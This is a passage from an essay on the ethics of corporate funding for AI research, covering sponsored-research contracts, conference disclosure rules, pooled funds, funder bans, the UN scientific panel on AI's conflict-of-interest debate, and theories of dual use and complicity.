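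Outsiders can't fully repeat the experiments, because the data and the trained model stay with the company. The contract also gives the firmest protection to material that contains no company data. A finding that sellers offer some groups of buyers worse deals would come from the data, so the company could contest it more easily.

Bergemann and colleagues say that companies already follow the same rule with their own staff, and cite AlphaGo, GPT-3 and PaLM, whose designs were public although the trained models were not. Those examples predate OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which left out the model's design. A company that keeps its designs secret has less reason to sign.

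Collaborations that don't need private data can have looser terms. In 2019, Berkeley's AI lab set up a research programme with Facebook, Amazon, Google, Samsung and Wave Computing. Facebook AI (2019) said it expected researchers to publish all the work and open-source the code. This spreads the gains beyond the sponsors, since a rival firm, a hospital or a student in another country can use the code.

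### Facebook's gift to Munich

In January 2019, Facebook announced $7.5 million over five years for an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich. The university had set up a centre for technology and society in 2012, and it said the gift would speed up its existing strategy.

The institute's director, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, said that written terms left it "entirely free" to choose its research, and that he would not have taken the money otherwise, according to Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019). He planned to spend it on doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers rather than permanent professorships, to reduce the pressure to win a second grant. He was also looking for other donors. In DWIH New York's *An Interview with Christoph Lütge*, he said that the institute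 had no obligations to Facebook and that nobody from the company would sit on its advisory board.

These terms are good, and better than those in many sponsored research agreements. But the argument about temporary posts is only partly convincing. No professor would lose a job if Facebook stopped paying, but the younger researchers would soon need new jobs, and Facebook hires people with their skills. Facebook (2019) also said it looked forward to offering an "industry perspective on academic research proposals". The institute could ignore that advice, but doing so would be harder if it hoped for more money.

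Lütge also said in the interview that governments should be cautious about regulation and rely on ethical guidelines first. Even if he held this view long before he met anyone from Facebook, a company that wants to avoid new laws can gain by funding an ethicist who already holds it, and the promise of academic freedom does not prevent this.

### The NSF and Amazon programme

Amazon and the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of American computer science, each paid about half of a $20 million programme on fairness in AI that ran for three years from 2019. As a different safeguard, the NSF chose the projects through its usual peer review and Amazon had no part in the selection, as Henry Kautz of the NSF confirmed, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). Under the rules in NSF (2021), people who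 worked for Amazon could take part only if their main job was elsewhere and they acted solely in that other role.

Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI* defends the programme and reports 21 funded projects in its first two years. One team was testing whether ordinary users could audit an online system by pooling data on how it treated them. Another asked people what would make a bail algorithm fair. Suppose an algorithm is wrong about 20 of every 100 defendants in each of two racial groups, but 15 of the mistakes in one group keep people in jail needlessly, compared with 5 in the other. The algorithm is equally accurate for both groups, but the first suffers more. Respondents slightly preferred equal rates of needless jailing to equal accuracy. That counts against COMPAS, a well-known commercial system that was equally accurate for both groups but made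 more mistakes of this kind about Black defendants. COMPAS isn't an Amazon product, so the study doesn't test whether grantees would criticise their sponsor.

Brookings also argues that a company takes more notice of research it has helped to fund. Its example is Sandra Wachter of Oxford, who was delighted to learn that Amazon had built a fairness measure she advocated into its cloud service, where thousands of data scientists could use it. This shows how much good a company can do by adopting academic work, but it also suggests that Amazon will adopt work it didn't fund through the programme, since only US institutions could apply. Brookings discloses that it receives donations from Amazon and the NSF.

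Bill Howe of the University of Washington welcomed the programme as the first of its kind and long overdue, according to Government Technology's *Amazon's Role in AI Fairness Research Raises Eyebrows*. His colleague Nicholas Weber objected that Amazon would see who applied, could offer students internships, and would host an annual meeting of grant winners. Amazon, like the government, also got a royalty-free right to use the resulting technology.

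Weber's best point was that researchers who wanted to avoid Amazon's money could no longer apply to the public programme that suited them best. Someone who turns down a Google award loses only that award, but these researchers also lost access to public money.

Amazon also helped set the programme's aims. The call for proposals said that funded projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". A team that wanted to show that police should not use face recognition at all would have had trouble fitting that description, even if the peer review was fair.

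### Is the money tainted?

William Booth, the founder of the Salvation Army, reportedly said that the only trouble with tainted money was that there wasn't enough of it. Quartz quoted the remark after news broke that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had taken donations from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. People who disagree with Booth may object that a university that takes such money profits from a past wrong, endorses the donor, or helps the donor do the next wrong.

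A university that accepts money made through wrongdoing profits from the wrong, but the wrong has already happened, and returning the money doesn't undo it. Ethics Unwrapped describes a disagreement about the Sackler family, whose company sold the painkiller OxyContin. The philosopher Paul Woodruff concluded that the Sacklers had no right to keep their fortune and should give it to charity. The writer Anand Giridharadas concluded that charities should refuse it, which leaves the money with the Sacklers. Woodruff's view seems better, although the victims have a stronger claim to the money than any university. Technology companies earn most of their money from lawful advertising, software and computing services, so the objection to profiting from wrongdoing applies to them only in part.

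Whether accepting a gift endorses the donor depends on how other people interpret it. Kalynne Pudner, answering a reader's question on AskPhilosophers (2008), called endorsement a weak reason to refuse, because the critic has to show that people take acceptance for approval. They're more likely to do so when a company announces a new ethics institute than when it pays for a student's flight. A university can't solve the problem by hiding the donor, because that keeps outsiders from judging the gift. ProMarket recounts how the MIT Media Lab did this with Epstein's donations.

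The most serious charge is that researchers enable a company's next wrong, because someone could still prevent that harm. As with the grant for bird migration, the charge depends on what the company gets back. Facebook got goodwill and some informal advice from Munich. Amazon got a right to use the technology from the NSF programme. The marketplace got a trained negotiating system that it alone could sell. A university that accepts a gift therefore usually endorses the company to some extent but enables it very little, while a sponsored research agreement can enable a company a great deal without any publicity.

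An opinion piece in the Star Tribune gives the best reason to refuse even a harmless gift. Refusing penalizes wrongdoing by denying the donor a better reputation, much as universities once penalized wrongdoing by selling their South African investments. But this works only if the donor notices, so a professor who quietly doesn't apply for an award doesn't penalize the company.

### Answers to the case for refusing

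Defenders answer the complicity argument by pointing to what the technology has done for people. LeCun cites automatic emergency braking, which relies on a kind of neural network he pioneered. He credits the braking with a 40% fall in frontal collisions. Defenders also say that if a researcher refused the work, someone else would usually do it. Critics reply that researchers contribute to particular products, and that lives saved by car brakes don't justify helping to build a surveillance system. LeCun's example also supports open publication better than it supports taking company money. He dates the sudden popularity of these networks to 2013, when Facebook's AI lab was just starting, and carmakers could read the papers without researchers holding joint posts at universities and companies.

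Defenders answer concerns about independence by pointing to terms like Lütge's. They add that every funder has interests, including armies and ministries, and that a rule against imperfect funders would exclude most of the available money. Public money is also scarce, and Fortune (2025) quoted LeCun as saying that the US seemed "set on destroying its public research funding system".

Many academics also see funding bans as a threat to academic freedom. Callender reports that the American Association of University Professors opposed bans on tobacco money for this reason, and that a University of California faculty council rejected one by 43 votes to 4 in 2007. This is an argument against universities forbidding staff to take grants, but it gives individual academics no reason to accept one, since they are equally free to refuse.

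Abebe's argument that company money shifts what a whole field studies is still the best reply on independence. David Evan Harris of Berkeley makes a similar point, according to CITRIS's *Is Silicon Valley pricing academics out of AI research?*. So does Callender, who thinks universities can ban some funders without banning them all. He would ban industries that systematically undermine science, for example by attacking researchers and hiding behind front groups. He mentions data science as one such industry, but his detailed case is about fossil fuels. Defenders of technology companies can fairly ask for evidence as strong as the evidence against tobacco.

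Lütge answers the legitimacy argument by saying he sees nothing wrong with a company improving its reputation if the research also makes algorithms fairer or safer for many people. Raja Chatila, a robotics professor in Paris, told Times Higher Education that it was legitimate for industry to fund ethics research, but that this should not absolve companies of responsibility. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* also accepts that both sides have legitimate reasons to collaborate, and lists public trust among the benefits to companies.

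As with the Partnership on AI, though, the company benefits first. Lütge warned that Facebook couldn't just hand over the money and ignore the findings. But the terms he described placed no obligations on either side, so Facebook didn't have to change any product.

Defenders answer the bargaining argument by saying that a strike would deprive students of stipends, computing power and a route into jobs. They also argue that academics have more influence by working with companies than by refusing to. Kate Devlin of King's College London argued in Times Higher Education's *Can the academy rein in Big Tech?* (2022) that academics can both advise companies and criticise them, as long as they "look for strings". In August 2026, Remzi Arpaci-Dusseau, the founding dean of a new computing and AI college at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, described universities as both a counterbalance to industry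 and a place to build new companies, according to WisBusiness' *UW AI dean says universities should be ‘counterbalance’ to industry* (2026).

The marketplace contract partly supports the second answer. A few researchers bargained with a company and got it to give up its claim to their methods. They bargained over who owned the research and who could publish it, but the company kept exclusive commercial rights to the trained negotiator, so it could still decide whose side the negotiator would take in a sale.

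## The case for rules set by institutions, from disclosure to bans

The researchers won better terms in the marketplace contract by joining the negotiation themselves. A professor with less time or a weaker legal office might have signed the company's first draft. People who take the third position think researchers shouldn't have to negotiate such terms alone. They want universities, conferences, journals and funders to set rules for everyone.

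One reason is unequal bargaining power, which Leiden University (2026), in its summary of the Leiden Declaration, gives as grounds for collective action. Another reason is competition. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue that voluntary restraint punishes those who practise it, because less scrupulous rivals take the money. Their subject is military AI, but the same reasoning applies to company grants. They offer a toy model in which each institution chooses a level of restraint *r* between 0 and 1 and gets a payoff of

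0.8(1 − *r*)*s* + 0.3*r* − 0.6*r*²

where *s* is the average restraint of its competitors. The first part is what an institution gains by taking opportunities that others pass up, the second is its reputation for ethics, and the third is the cost of holding back. If every institution does what is best for itself, they all end up at *r* = 0.15.

Sahoo and colleagues then assume that a binding rule holds everyone at the level it sets, so the model doesn't prove that rules work. But their formula can give the common level that would suit the institutions best. If all of them must choose the same *r*, the payoff becomes 1.1*r* − 1.4*r*², which is highest at about 0.39. They would all prefer a rule more than twice as strict as their own choices. Total restraint, at *r* = 1, would leave them worse off than no rule. The numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out harm to anyone outside the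 institutions. Still, it explains how a professor can take a Google grant and, without hypocrisy, vote for a rule against such grants.

The possible rules run from disclosure, the mildest, through contract terms, pooled funds and sequestration to a ban on particular funders.

### Disclosure

A disclosure rule makes researchers declare their company ties, so that readers can decide how far to trust the work. NeurIPS requires researchers whose papers are accepted to declare their funding and any competing interests. The *Funding Transparency Statement* covers outside support for the work in the 36 months before submission, including support for staff and data labelling. Researchers add the statement after their paper is accepted, so it can't affect the decision to accept it.

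FAccT's *Funding Sources Disclosure*, written for the 2023 conference, requires more detail. Authors must state what part each funder, sponsor or employer played in designing the study, collecting and analysing the data, approving the manuscript and deciding to submit it. They must also declare financial interests in organisations that the paper may affect. Such a statement on the Pymetrics audit could have shown readers whether the company had a say in submitting it. But these statements appear only in papers, so they don't help when a company prevents a bad result from being published.

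The other two large machine-learning conferences have asked for less. ICML has long advised authors, in its paper template, to thank funding agencies and corporate sponsors in the final version. In recent years, ICLR's author guide has listed conflicts of interest and sponsorship among the topics an optional ethics statement can cover.

Conferences also have rules about who may review a paper. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* for 2026 counts family members, close friends, doctoral supervisors and students, and co-authors from the last three years as personal conflicts. NeurIPS also hides papers from reviewers who have declared a conflict with the same institution as an author, also covering the last three years. These rules should keep a Google employee from reviewing a colleague's paper. But the list of personal conflicts doesn't mention grants, so a professor whose students are funded by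 Google can review Google's papers unless the professor declares a conflict. The Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes FAccT's papers, says that a credible policy "cannot rely solely on individuals" to judge their own conflicts.

Sponsorship has separate rules. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, gives sponsors no say over papers, tutorials, invited speakers, programme committees or best-paper awards. Under its *Sponsorship COI Policy*, ACL also promises to name its sponsors and disclose what they get in return. These rules stop a company from buying a speaking slot, but they don't stop its employees from serving on the committees that choose speakers.

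FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* says that sponsors' money makes the conference cheaper to attend but raises concerns about independence and legitimacy. The conference suspended Google's sponsorship in 2021. Its later *Sponsorship Policy Review* (2023) covers transparency, procedures for evaluating sponsors, and limits on their influence.

Disclosure leaves the conflict of interest in place, and authors often don't comply with disclosure rules. Even when they do, readers learn only that a bias is possible, not its size or direction. A reader can set aside one funded study when ten unfunded studies address the same question, but can hardly set aside every funded study when companies fund half the field.

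### Contracts that protect publication

Universities can go further and refuse any contract that lets a company block a paper, as many already do. A common rule strengthens professors' negotiating position, because they can tell the company that the university won't sign. It addresses the crudest kind of interference, in which a company suppresses a result it dislikes.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which grew out of a conference of about 60 people in Leiden in September 2025, sets out what institutions and companies could add. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. Besides the legal help and public laboratories already mentioned, it asks funders to consider its values when they assess joint projects with industry, and professional societies to draft sample licences that protect authors. It also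 says that publishing agreements should let authors keep their work out of training data, and that governments should regulate the AI industry and pay for public computing.

The declaration asks companies that work with mathematicians to meet, at a minimum, the standards that mathematicians expect of one another. Collaborations must also respect the freedom of employees and contributors to "speak openly about corporate policies and priorities". That goes beyond the usual contract terms, which protect a paper's publication but may not protect a researcher who criticises the sponsor in a newspaper. The declaration relies on companies to agree to this, and it acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions. A university could instead require the same promise in every sponsored research agreement.

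The declaration calls on mathematicians to enter only partnerships that respect its values and to withdraw from harmful work if necessary, but not to refuse company money altogether. It asks authors to disclose the software and computing resources they used, but has no matching rule about who paid them, which is odd given how strongly it warns about companies' influence.

Sahoo and colleagues want contracts to cover later uses as well. They propose university committees that could veto the transfer or deployment of research when there is a credible risk of military use, abusive surveillance or breaches of international law. The committees would include people from the communities at risk, and researchers could appeal. Two of the four authors list Meta and Amazon among their affiliations, so the idea has some support inside the companies it would bind. But the veto would not cover inquiry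 or publication, so a company could use a team's published method and code without asking for a transfer. The veto would matter mainly for what a university can still withhold, such as patents, private data and unreleased models.

Even a perfect contract protects only the study the company chose to fund. Callender points out that academics also write policy reports, newspaper articles and comments on proposed regulations, most of which get little or no peer review. A company can gain from these without influencing a research paper. It can also decline to renew a grant without breaching the contract.

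### Pooled funds

In a pooled fund, several donors pay into one pot and independent reviewers award the grants without telling researchers whose money they receive, so researchers can't tailor their findings to please a particular donor. Because donors don't choose who gets funded, the pool also reduces industrial selection, the bias that arises when a company funds researchers whose methods already tend to suit it, even if the company doesn't influence their work.

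The NSF's programme with Amazon partly separated researchers from the company, since the NSF chose the projects, but it was public knowledge that Amazon was paying about half. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution in the United States, is a longer-running example. It gets its core funding in roughly equal shares from the Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, and its own scientific committees choose the studies. Researchers know that carmakers contribute, but no single carmaker can reward a researcher for a convenient result.

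Hiding the donor works badly when there are few donors. If Google supplied 80% of a pool for AI research, grantees could probably guess who had funded them. They would also know that the whole pool depends on an industry that prefers light regulation. Readers still need to know where the money comes from, so the fund should publish its donors' names and how much each gave, while keeping secret which donor's money went to which project.

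Companies may also give less to a pool, because an anonymous contribution brings them very little of the goodwill or contact with promising students that they get from a named award. A pool also cannot replace access to a company's private data or unreleased models, since the researcher has to know which company is providing them.

### Sequestration

Sequestration means removing or sharply limiting a conflict of interest rather than disclosing it. It can apply to one decision, as when a committee member leaves the room, or to a whole subject, as Abdalla and Abdalla suggest for AI ethics. It spares readers from guessing how a tie affected the work, because the person doing the work doesn't have one.

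Banning financial ties can leave too few eligible experts. In 1990, *The New England Journal of Medicine* barred people from writing editorials and review articles about the products of companies in which they had a financial interest. In 2002 it loosened the rule to allow small interests, up to $10,000 a year from a company. Its editors said they had published only one review of a new drug treatment in the previous two years because so many experts had ties.

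AI ethics could have the same problem. In Abdalla and Abdalla's survey, a rule against anyone with a past company grant would have left 14 of the 33 ethics faculty whose direct funding was known. If the rule also covered past fellowships, internships and jobs, it would have left one of the 33 for whom that information was known. A three-year limit, like the one NeurIPS uses for reviewers, would presumably leave many more, but it would also admit someone whose lab a company funded until four years ago.

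A narrow rule seems more workable. A university could allow company grants in general but forbid researchers to audit a product while its maker funds them. Most technical researchers would lose nothing, and the few people who judge companies' products would be easier to believe. Company money would still shift what the rest of the field studies.

### The dispute over the UN's AI panel

The United Nations has had to choose among these rules for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 to write yearly assessments of AI's opportunities and risks. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants. The members include a senior director at Google DeepMind and a principal research scientist at Microsoft, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026).

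The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had proposed a stricter design for the UN panel, in which experts would have no direct ties to industry or government. The UN chose disclosure instead. Its *FAQ* says members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict.

The FAQ contains no promise to publish these disclosures. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report, published in July 2026, contained no declarations of members' interests. The report listed the panel's funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions. The lack of declarations in the report doesn't contradict the FAQ, because members may have filed declarations that the UN didn't publish.

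Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps its experts' declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. They want the AI panel to publish its members' declarations, set up a committee that can make members step aside, and pool donors' money so that none of it is tied to a particular output. They say the missing declarations are not evidence that companies have captured the AI panel.

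Part of the problem goes back to the AI panel's founding. The resolution that created it didn't specify a process for setting its rules of procedure, because governments couldn't agree on one, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. At the IPCC, by contrast, a meeting of all member states decides the conflict-of-interest policy.

The dispute grew in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation for the British newspaper Byline Times, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The headline goes further than the UN's own FAQ, which predates the article. In the FAQ, the UN confirms that members must disclose conflicts but doesn't admit to any particular one. Even a full admission wouldn't mean that the panel's findings were biased.

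News reports had named the Google DeepMind and Microsoft employees in February. A link to a donor who also backed OpenAI is less direct than a job at DeepMind. If the UN thinks company staff can serve after disclosing their jobs, a more distant tie seems a weak reason to disqualify anyone who discloses it. Undisclosed ties would be more serious, and publishing the declarations would let outsiders check for them.

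Conflicts of interest can involve governments as well as companies. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Tucker and colleagues were also unsure whether states could filter the panel's reports. According to the FAQ, the findings don't need the UN's review or approval, which is fairly reassuring.

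The tobacco treaty is much stricter. Under the guidelines its parties adopted in 2008 for Article 5.3, nobody employed by the tobacco industry should sit on a government committee or advisory group that sets or carries out public health policy. The guidelines are based on the view that the industry's interests and public health can't be reconciled. Few governments believe that about AI companies, and people who know how companies build the newest models are of some use to an expert panel on AI. The UN panel also has only an advisory role. But it could still draw on that knowledge by hearing from company scientists as witnesses, without giving them a vote on the report.

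### Bans on named funders

Under a ban, a university refuses a funder's money on behalf of all its staff. Harvard's school of public health banned tobacco money in 2002, and its medical school did so in 2004. Callender reports that Johns Hopkins, Ohio State and others followed, but that Stanford and the University of California rejected bans after long fights, and that most universities have none. The University of California's governing board compromised in 2007 by requiring a scientific committee to review any proposal for tobacco funding before the university could accept the money.

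Campaigners now want similar rules for fossil fuel companies. In a letter from the group Fossil Free Research, more than 800 academics have asked universities to refuse these companies' money for climate research. An oil company could still pay for work on medieval history, because the restriction would apply to only one subject. A rule for AI companies could likewise cover only research on AI's effects on society and still let them fund work on compilers.

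Princeton excluded companies based on what they produce. In 2022 its trustees voted to dissociate from 90 companies in thermal coal and tar sands, the most polluting parts of the fossil fuel industry. The decision ended research funding from companies on the list, including ExxonMobil, and Princeton set up a fund to replace some of the lost money. BP was not on the list and could keep funding Princeton's climate research. Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam instead suspended new funding from groups that don't comply with the Paris climate agreement, so a company can become eligible again if it changes its plans.

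In 2019 Berkeley, MIT, Oxford, Stanford and several other universities stopped taking new money from Huawei, a large Chinese telecoms company, because they worried about its links to the Chinese government and about intellectual property. Some staff complained that this violated their academic freedom, but the precedent makes it harder for those universities to claim they could never refuse a technology company's money.

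Unlike milder rules, a ban ends the tie between researchers and the company, denies the company the good reputation it would gain from the association, and prevents one professor from accepting what another refuses. But it also harms people who never agreed to it, including students whose projects lose funding, and it treats harmless projects the same as dangerous ones.

### Whose academic freedom?

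The main objection to a ban is that scholars should make this choice themselves. Academic freedom began partly as a defence against rich outsiders. In 1915 the University of Pennsylvania dismissed the economist Scott Nearing, who had campaigned against child labour in a state whose industries relied on it. Many of the university's trustees had links to those industries. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), founded that year, ruled that the university had violated his academic freedom. Callender finds it awkward that people now cite the same freedom to defend taking corporate money.

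Callender breaks the freedom to do research into four choices: the topic, the method, the conclusions and whether to publish. A ban on Google's money formally restricts none of these, because a professor can still study anything and apply elsewhere for a grant. Opponents of the ban reply that research takes staff and equipment, so a researcher with only one willing funder can't study the topic if the university bans that funder. They want the university not to interfere when researchers find a willing funder, but they don't claim a right to funding.

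If universities had banned private funders, American research on guns might have stopped. For more than twenty years, the Dickey Act kept federal money away from research on gun control and the harms of guns, while private funders kept the work going.

The same objection is weaker for a theorist who wants a Google award, because many other funders pay for theory. It is strong for anyone who needs a company's private data or wants to study an unreleased model, since no other source exists. A university that bans all company ties would stop some of the research that critics of these companies most want. It would do better to ban company money and treat access to data and models separately.

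Supporters of bans argue that funding can damage the inquiry that academic freedom exists to protect. The tobacco researcher Stanton Glantz argued that universities had to turn down tobacco money to protect academic freedom. The AAUP prefers to safeguard inquiry by leaving academics in control of their methods and results. Callender thinks this approach is too individualistic, because a funder can mislead the public through a network of honest people, as the tobacco companies did.

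Callender borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon to show that a university may refuse such money. A monarch hires a counsellor to find out the truth about a subject. It would be irrational for the monarch to press for a different answer, because he is paying for the counsellor's honest opinion. Scanlon sees academic freedom as the same principle applied to universities. Callender adds outsiders who offer to pay some of the counsellors. If the monarch learns that an outsider is using the money to deceive the court, it is sensible to refuse it. Refusing can't violate academic freedom, because the whole purpose of academic freedom was to get honest advice.

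The argument depends on what a university is for. A religious college whose purpose is to defend scripture could restrict research on evolution without being irrational in Scanlon's sense. Callender therefore adds a second argument, that voters in a democracy need sources of knowledge that powerful interests don't control. On this view, a funder that pays only for true findings still does wrong if it picks them to distort the evidence as a whole.

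I think that is the right answer to the claim that academic freedom rules out every ban.

Callender accepts that it doesn't show that any particular ban is wise. It also covers only funders that set out to deceive. Abebe worried that company money shifts a whole field even when nobody deceives anyone. A pooled fund addresses that problem better than a ban on deceptive funders.

### Callender's test applied to AI companies

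Callender would judge a funder by its conduct and not, as Princeton did, by its products. He lists warning signs:

- It pressures authors, universities or journals to suppress unfavourable results.
- It writes papers that appear under other people's names.
- It attacks whistleblowers among its own staff.
- It hides its funding behind non-disclosure contracts.
- It creates fake journals.
- It pays for a lot of research that looks like a distraction.
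- It threatens independent scientists through their employers or with baseless lawsuits.
- It reanalyses data with dubious statistics.

No single sign settles the matter. The university has to ask whether deliberate deception is the best explanation of the whole pattern.

Some large technology companies show some of these signs. Google's leaked instructions about a positive tone look like pressure on authors, though those authors were its own employees. OpenAI's exit agreements let it cancel the vested shares of former staff who criticised it, until press reports in May 2024 led it to drop those terms. The clearest match is hidden funding. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI built with help from many academic mathematicians, some of whom did not know who was paying. Epoch AI said in January 2025 that its contract had kept it from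 revealing the funding until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had scored well on the problems.

There is no well-known case of an AI company using fake journals or ghost-written papers. Distraction is the hardest sign to check, because a good study of one risk looks the same whether the company paid for it out of curiosity or to draw attention away from another.

This evidence justifies asking hard questions of particular companies, but not banning AI companies as a group, because the signs come from different companies and no single one has shown the whole pattern. A university could require every funder to declare all its payments to the university's staff, and stop taking money from any company it caught hiding some. Brown University's president has proposed a narrower standard, under which Brown would not do business with organisations that directly support science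 disinformation, meaning false information that they spread knowingly and with intent to mislead. The FrontierMath contract would probably pass that standard, because keeping quiet about a payment isn't spreading a falsehood.

The test has two weaknesses. It favours companies that keep secrets well, since the best evidence against tobacco companies came out only through the courts. And a university that applied it evenly might also have to examine its public funders. Leber (2026) recounts in *How universities can extract themselves from the grips of corporations and Trump* that the Trump administration has frozen billions of dollars in university grants while demanding compliance. These freezes resemble an item on Callender's list, threats to scientists through their employers, but few American universities could afford to ban federal funding.

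Someone also has to decide when a company has crossed the line, and Callender offers no formula for this. A committee of academics that publishes its reasons would be safer than a governing board, given what Pennsylvania's trustees did to Nearing.

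## How far researchers answer for what others do with their work

Rules about who funds research have little effect on what other people later do with a published method, dataset or model. The police can download a tracking program whether Google or a public agency paid for it. The complicity argument for refusing company money assumes that researchers share responsibility for at least some of these uses, so its strength depends on which uses those are and how much responsibility researchers bear for them.

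### Two definitions of dual use

Language technology researchers usually discuss this problem as dual use, but they disagree about what the term covers. Hovy and Spruit introduced it to their field in *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing* (2016), where they apply it to research whose unintended consequences hurt people. For example, analyzing writing style can help historians work out who wrote an old text, but it can also help a government identify an anonymous dissident. Techniques for detecting fake reviews can also be used to write them.

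*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines dual use more narrowly, as "the intentional, harmful reuse of technology and scientific artefacts". Under this definition, dual use occurs only when someone deliberately hurts people with work that its makers developed without harmful intent.

The definitions differ on machine translation. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a program translating into English has to choose between them, and one trained on biased text may choose "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse. Hovy and Spruit's definition covers this because it is an unintended consequence that puts women at a disadvantage. Kaffee and colleagues explicitly exclude it because nobody is misusing the program.

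Kaffee and colleagues also exclude work whose main use they consider harmful, such as software that predicts which offenders will commit another crime. If the main use is already harmful, there is no harmful second use to worry about. But a team might build such software hoping to get low-risk prisoners released sooner, and under the broad definition that team has a dual-use problem. The researchers based a checklist for authors on their own definition and meant conferences to add it to existing ethics forms. Used alone, the checklist could miss some of the most harmful work.

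Another difficulty with the narrow definition is that, read literally, it would excuse a government that uses a text classifier to enforce a censorship law. Kaffee and colleagues say their definition is about violence, which they distinguish from sanction, meaning violence that those in power regard as justified. They can't intend to excuse such a government, because they list censorship and government surveillance among the harms that concerned the researchers they surveyed.

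How dual use is defined affects who gets the blame. If it always involves deliberate misuse, then a wrongdoer other than the researcher causes the harm, and the question is whether the researcher was complicit. The translation program may not have been deliberately misused by anyone, so the question there is whether the researchers were careless. Hovy and Spruit say that researchers "may not directly be held responsible" for unintended consequences but should acknowledge them and lead the discussion of them. They give no argument for the claim about responsibility, which is too generous to researchers who could easily have foreseen the consequences.

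Calling something dual use can also be a way of avoiding blame. Van Miltenburg (2025), in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, uses the broad definition but won't apply it to the poor treatment of the crowdworkers who rate language models' output, because researchers can simply treat those workers better.

### What responsibility depends on

How much researchers are to blame for a harmful use of their work depends on how foreseeable the use was, how close their work was to the harmful act, how much they contributed, whether they shared the wrongdoer's aim, and what else they could have done. Philosophers disagree about how much each factor matters.

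In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Heather Douglas argues that scientists have the same general duty as everyone else not to be reckless or negligent. Recklessness is knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, and negligence is failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. For a scientist, the standard is roughly what a competent colleague would have foreseen. Few physicists had reason to expect an atomic bomb when James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, but many did by 1939, after the discovery of nuclear fission.

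Douglas's duty also requires scientists to consider what will happen to people if a claim is false before they decide that the evidence for it is good enough. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) contrasts papers that described face recognition as convenient or close to human performance with the case of Robert Williams, whom police arrested because of a face recognition error. A researcher who reports high average accuracy without checking whom the system misidentifies has been careless in Douglas's sense. More testing won't remove every danger, though, because a system that made no mistakes would be even more useful to a government that wanted to track protesters.

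Kou and colleagues reject the view, which many machine-learning researchers would defend, that their job is to improve methods and social consequences are somebody else's job. They quote Douglas's point that a professional role brings duties "over and above the general responsibilities we all share". A doctor, for example, has extra duties to patients but still mustn't drive recklessly. Douglas adds that scientists could let other people weigh the consequences of research, but those people would need the authority to redirect or stop it. The university committees that Sahoo and colleagues propose would have some of that authority, so academics who dislike such committees have more reason to weigh the consequences themselves.

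When somebody else commits the wrong, it also matters how much the researcher contributed to it. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, treat complicity as a matter of degree, drawing partly on experience of emergency medical work in war zones. In a later précis, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), they specify that the contribution must be secondary and causal, or at least potentially causal. People who commit a wrong together are each fully responsible for it, which makes them more than complicit. Merely pardoning a past wrong may fall short of complicity, because it does nothing to bring the wrong about. Between these extremes, the degree of complicity depends on how close, reversible and frequent the contribution was.

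Lepora and Goodin combine several factors into a formula for blame. The online notes *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* list them as follows:

- how bad the main wrong is
- how responsible the contributor is, which depends on whether they acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing and knew it was wrong
- how much they contributed, which depends on how central, close and reversible their part was and whether they helped with the planning
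- how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose

Under the formula, a contributor can bear some blame even if the last factor is zero. "I never wanted them to use it for that" is therefore a reason to blame a researcher less, but not a complete defence. Lepora and Goodin also think a complicit act can be right if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. An aid worker who pays a militia to get through a roadblock helps the militia, but may still be right to pay. So even a researcher who would be complicit in a company's wrongs needs to ask what the work would achieve before refusing it.

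In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that accountability doesn't have to depend on causal contribution. He rejects the common assumptions that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and only if they could control it. In a big organisation, the harm may have been going to happen without any particular member, and on those assumptions nobody would be accountable for what they all did. Kutz argues instead, as Pauer-Studer (2018) explains in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, that anyone who intentionally takes part in a group's wrong is accountable for what the group does, whatever difference their own part made.

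Kutz gives the example of Miriam, who has pacifist leanings and works in a university laboratory on technology that the US Defense Department pays for and will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, so her intention must include the funder's goal. He says much the same about an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines.

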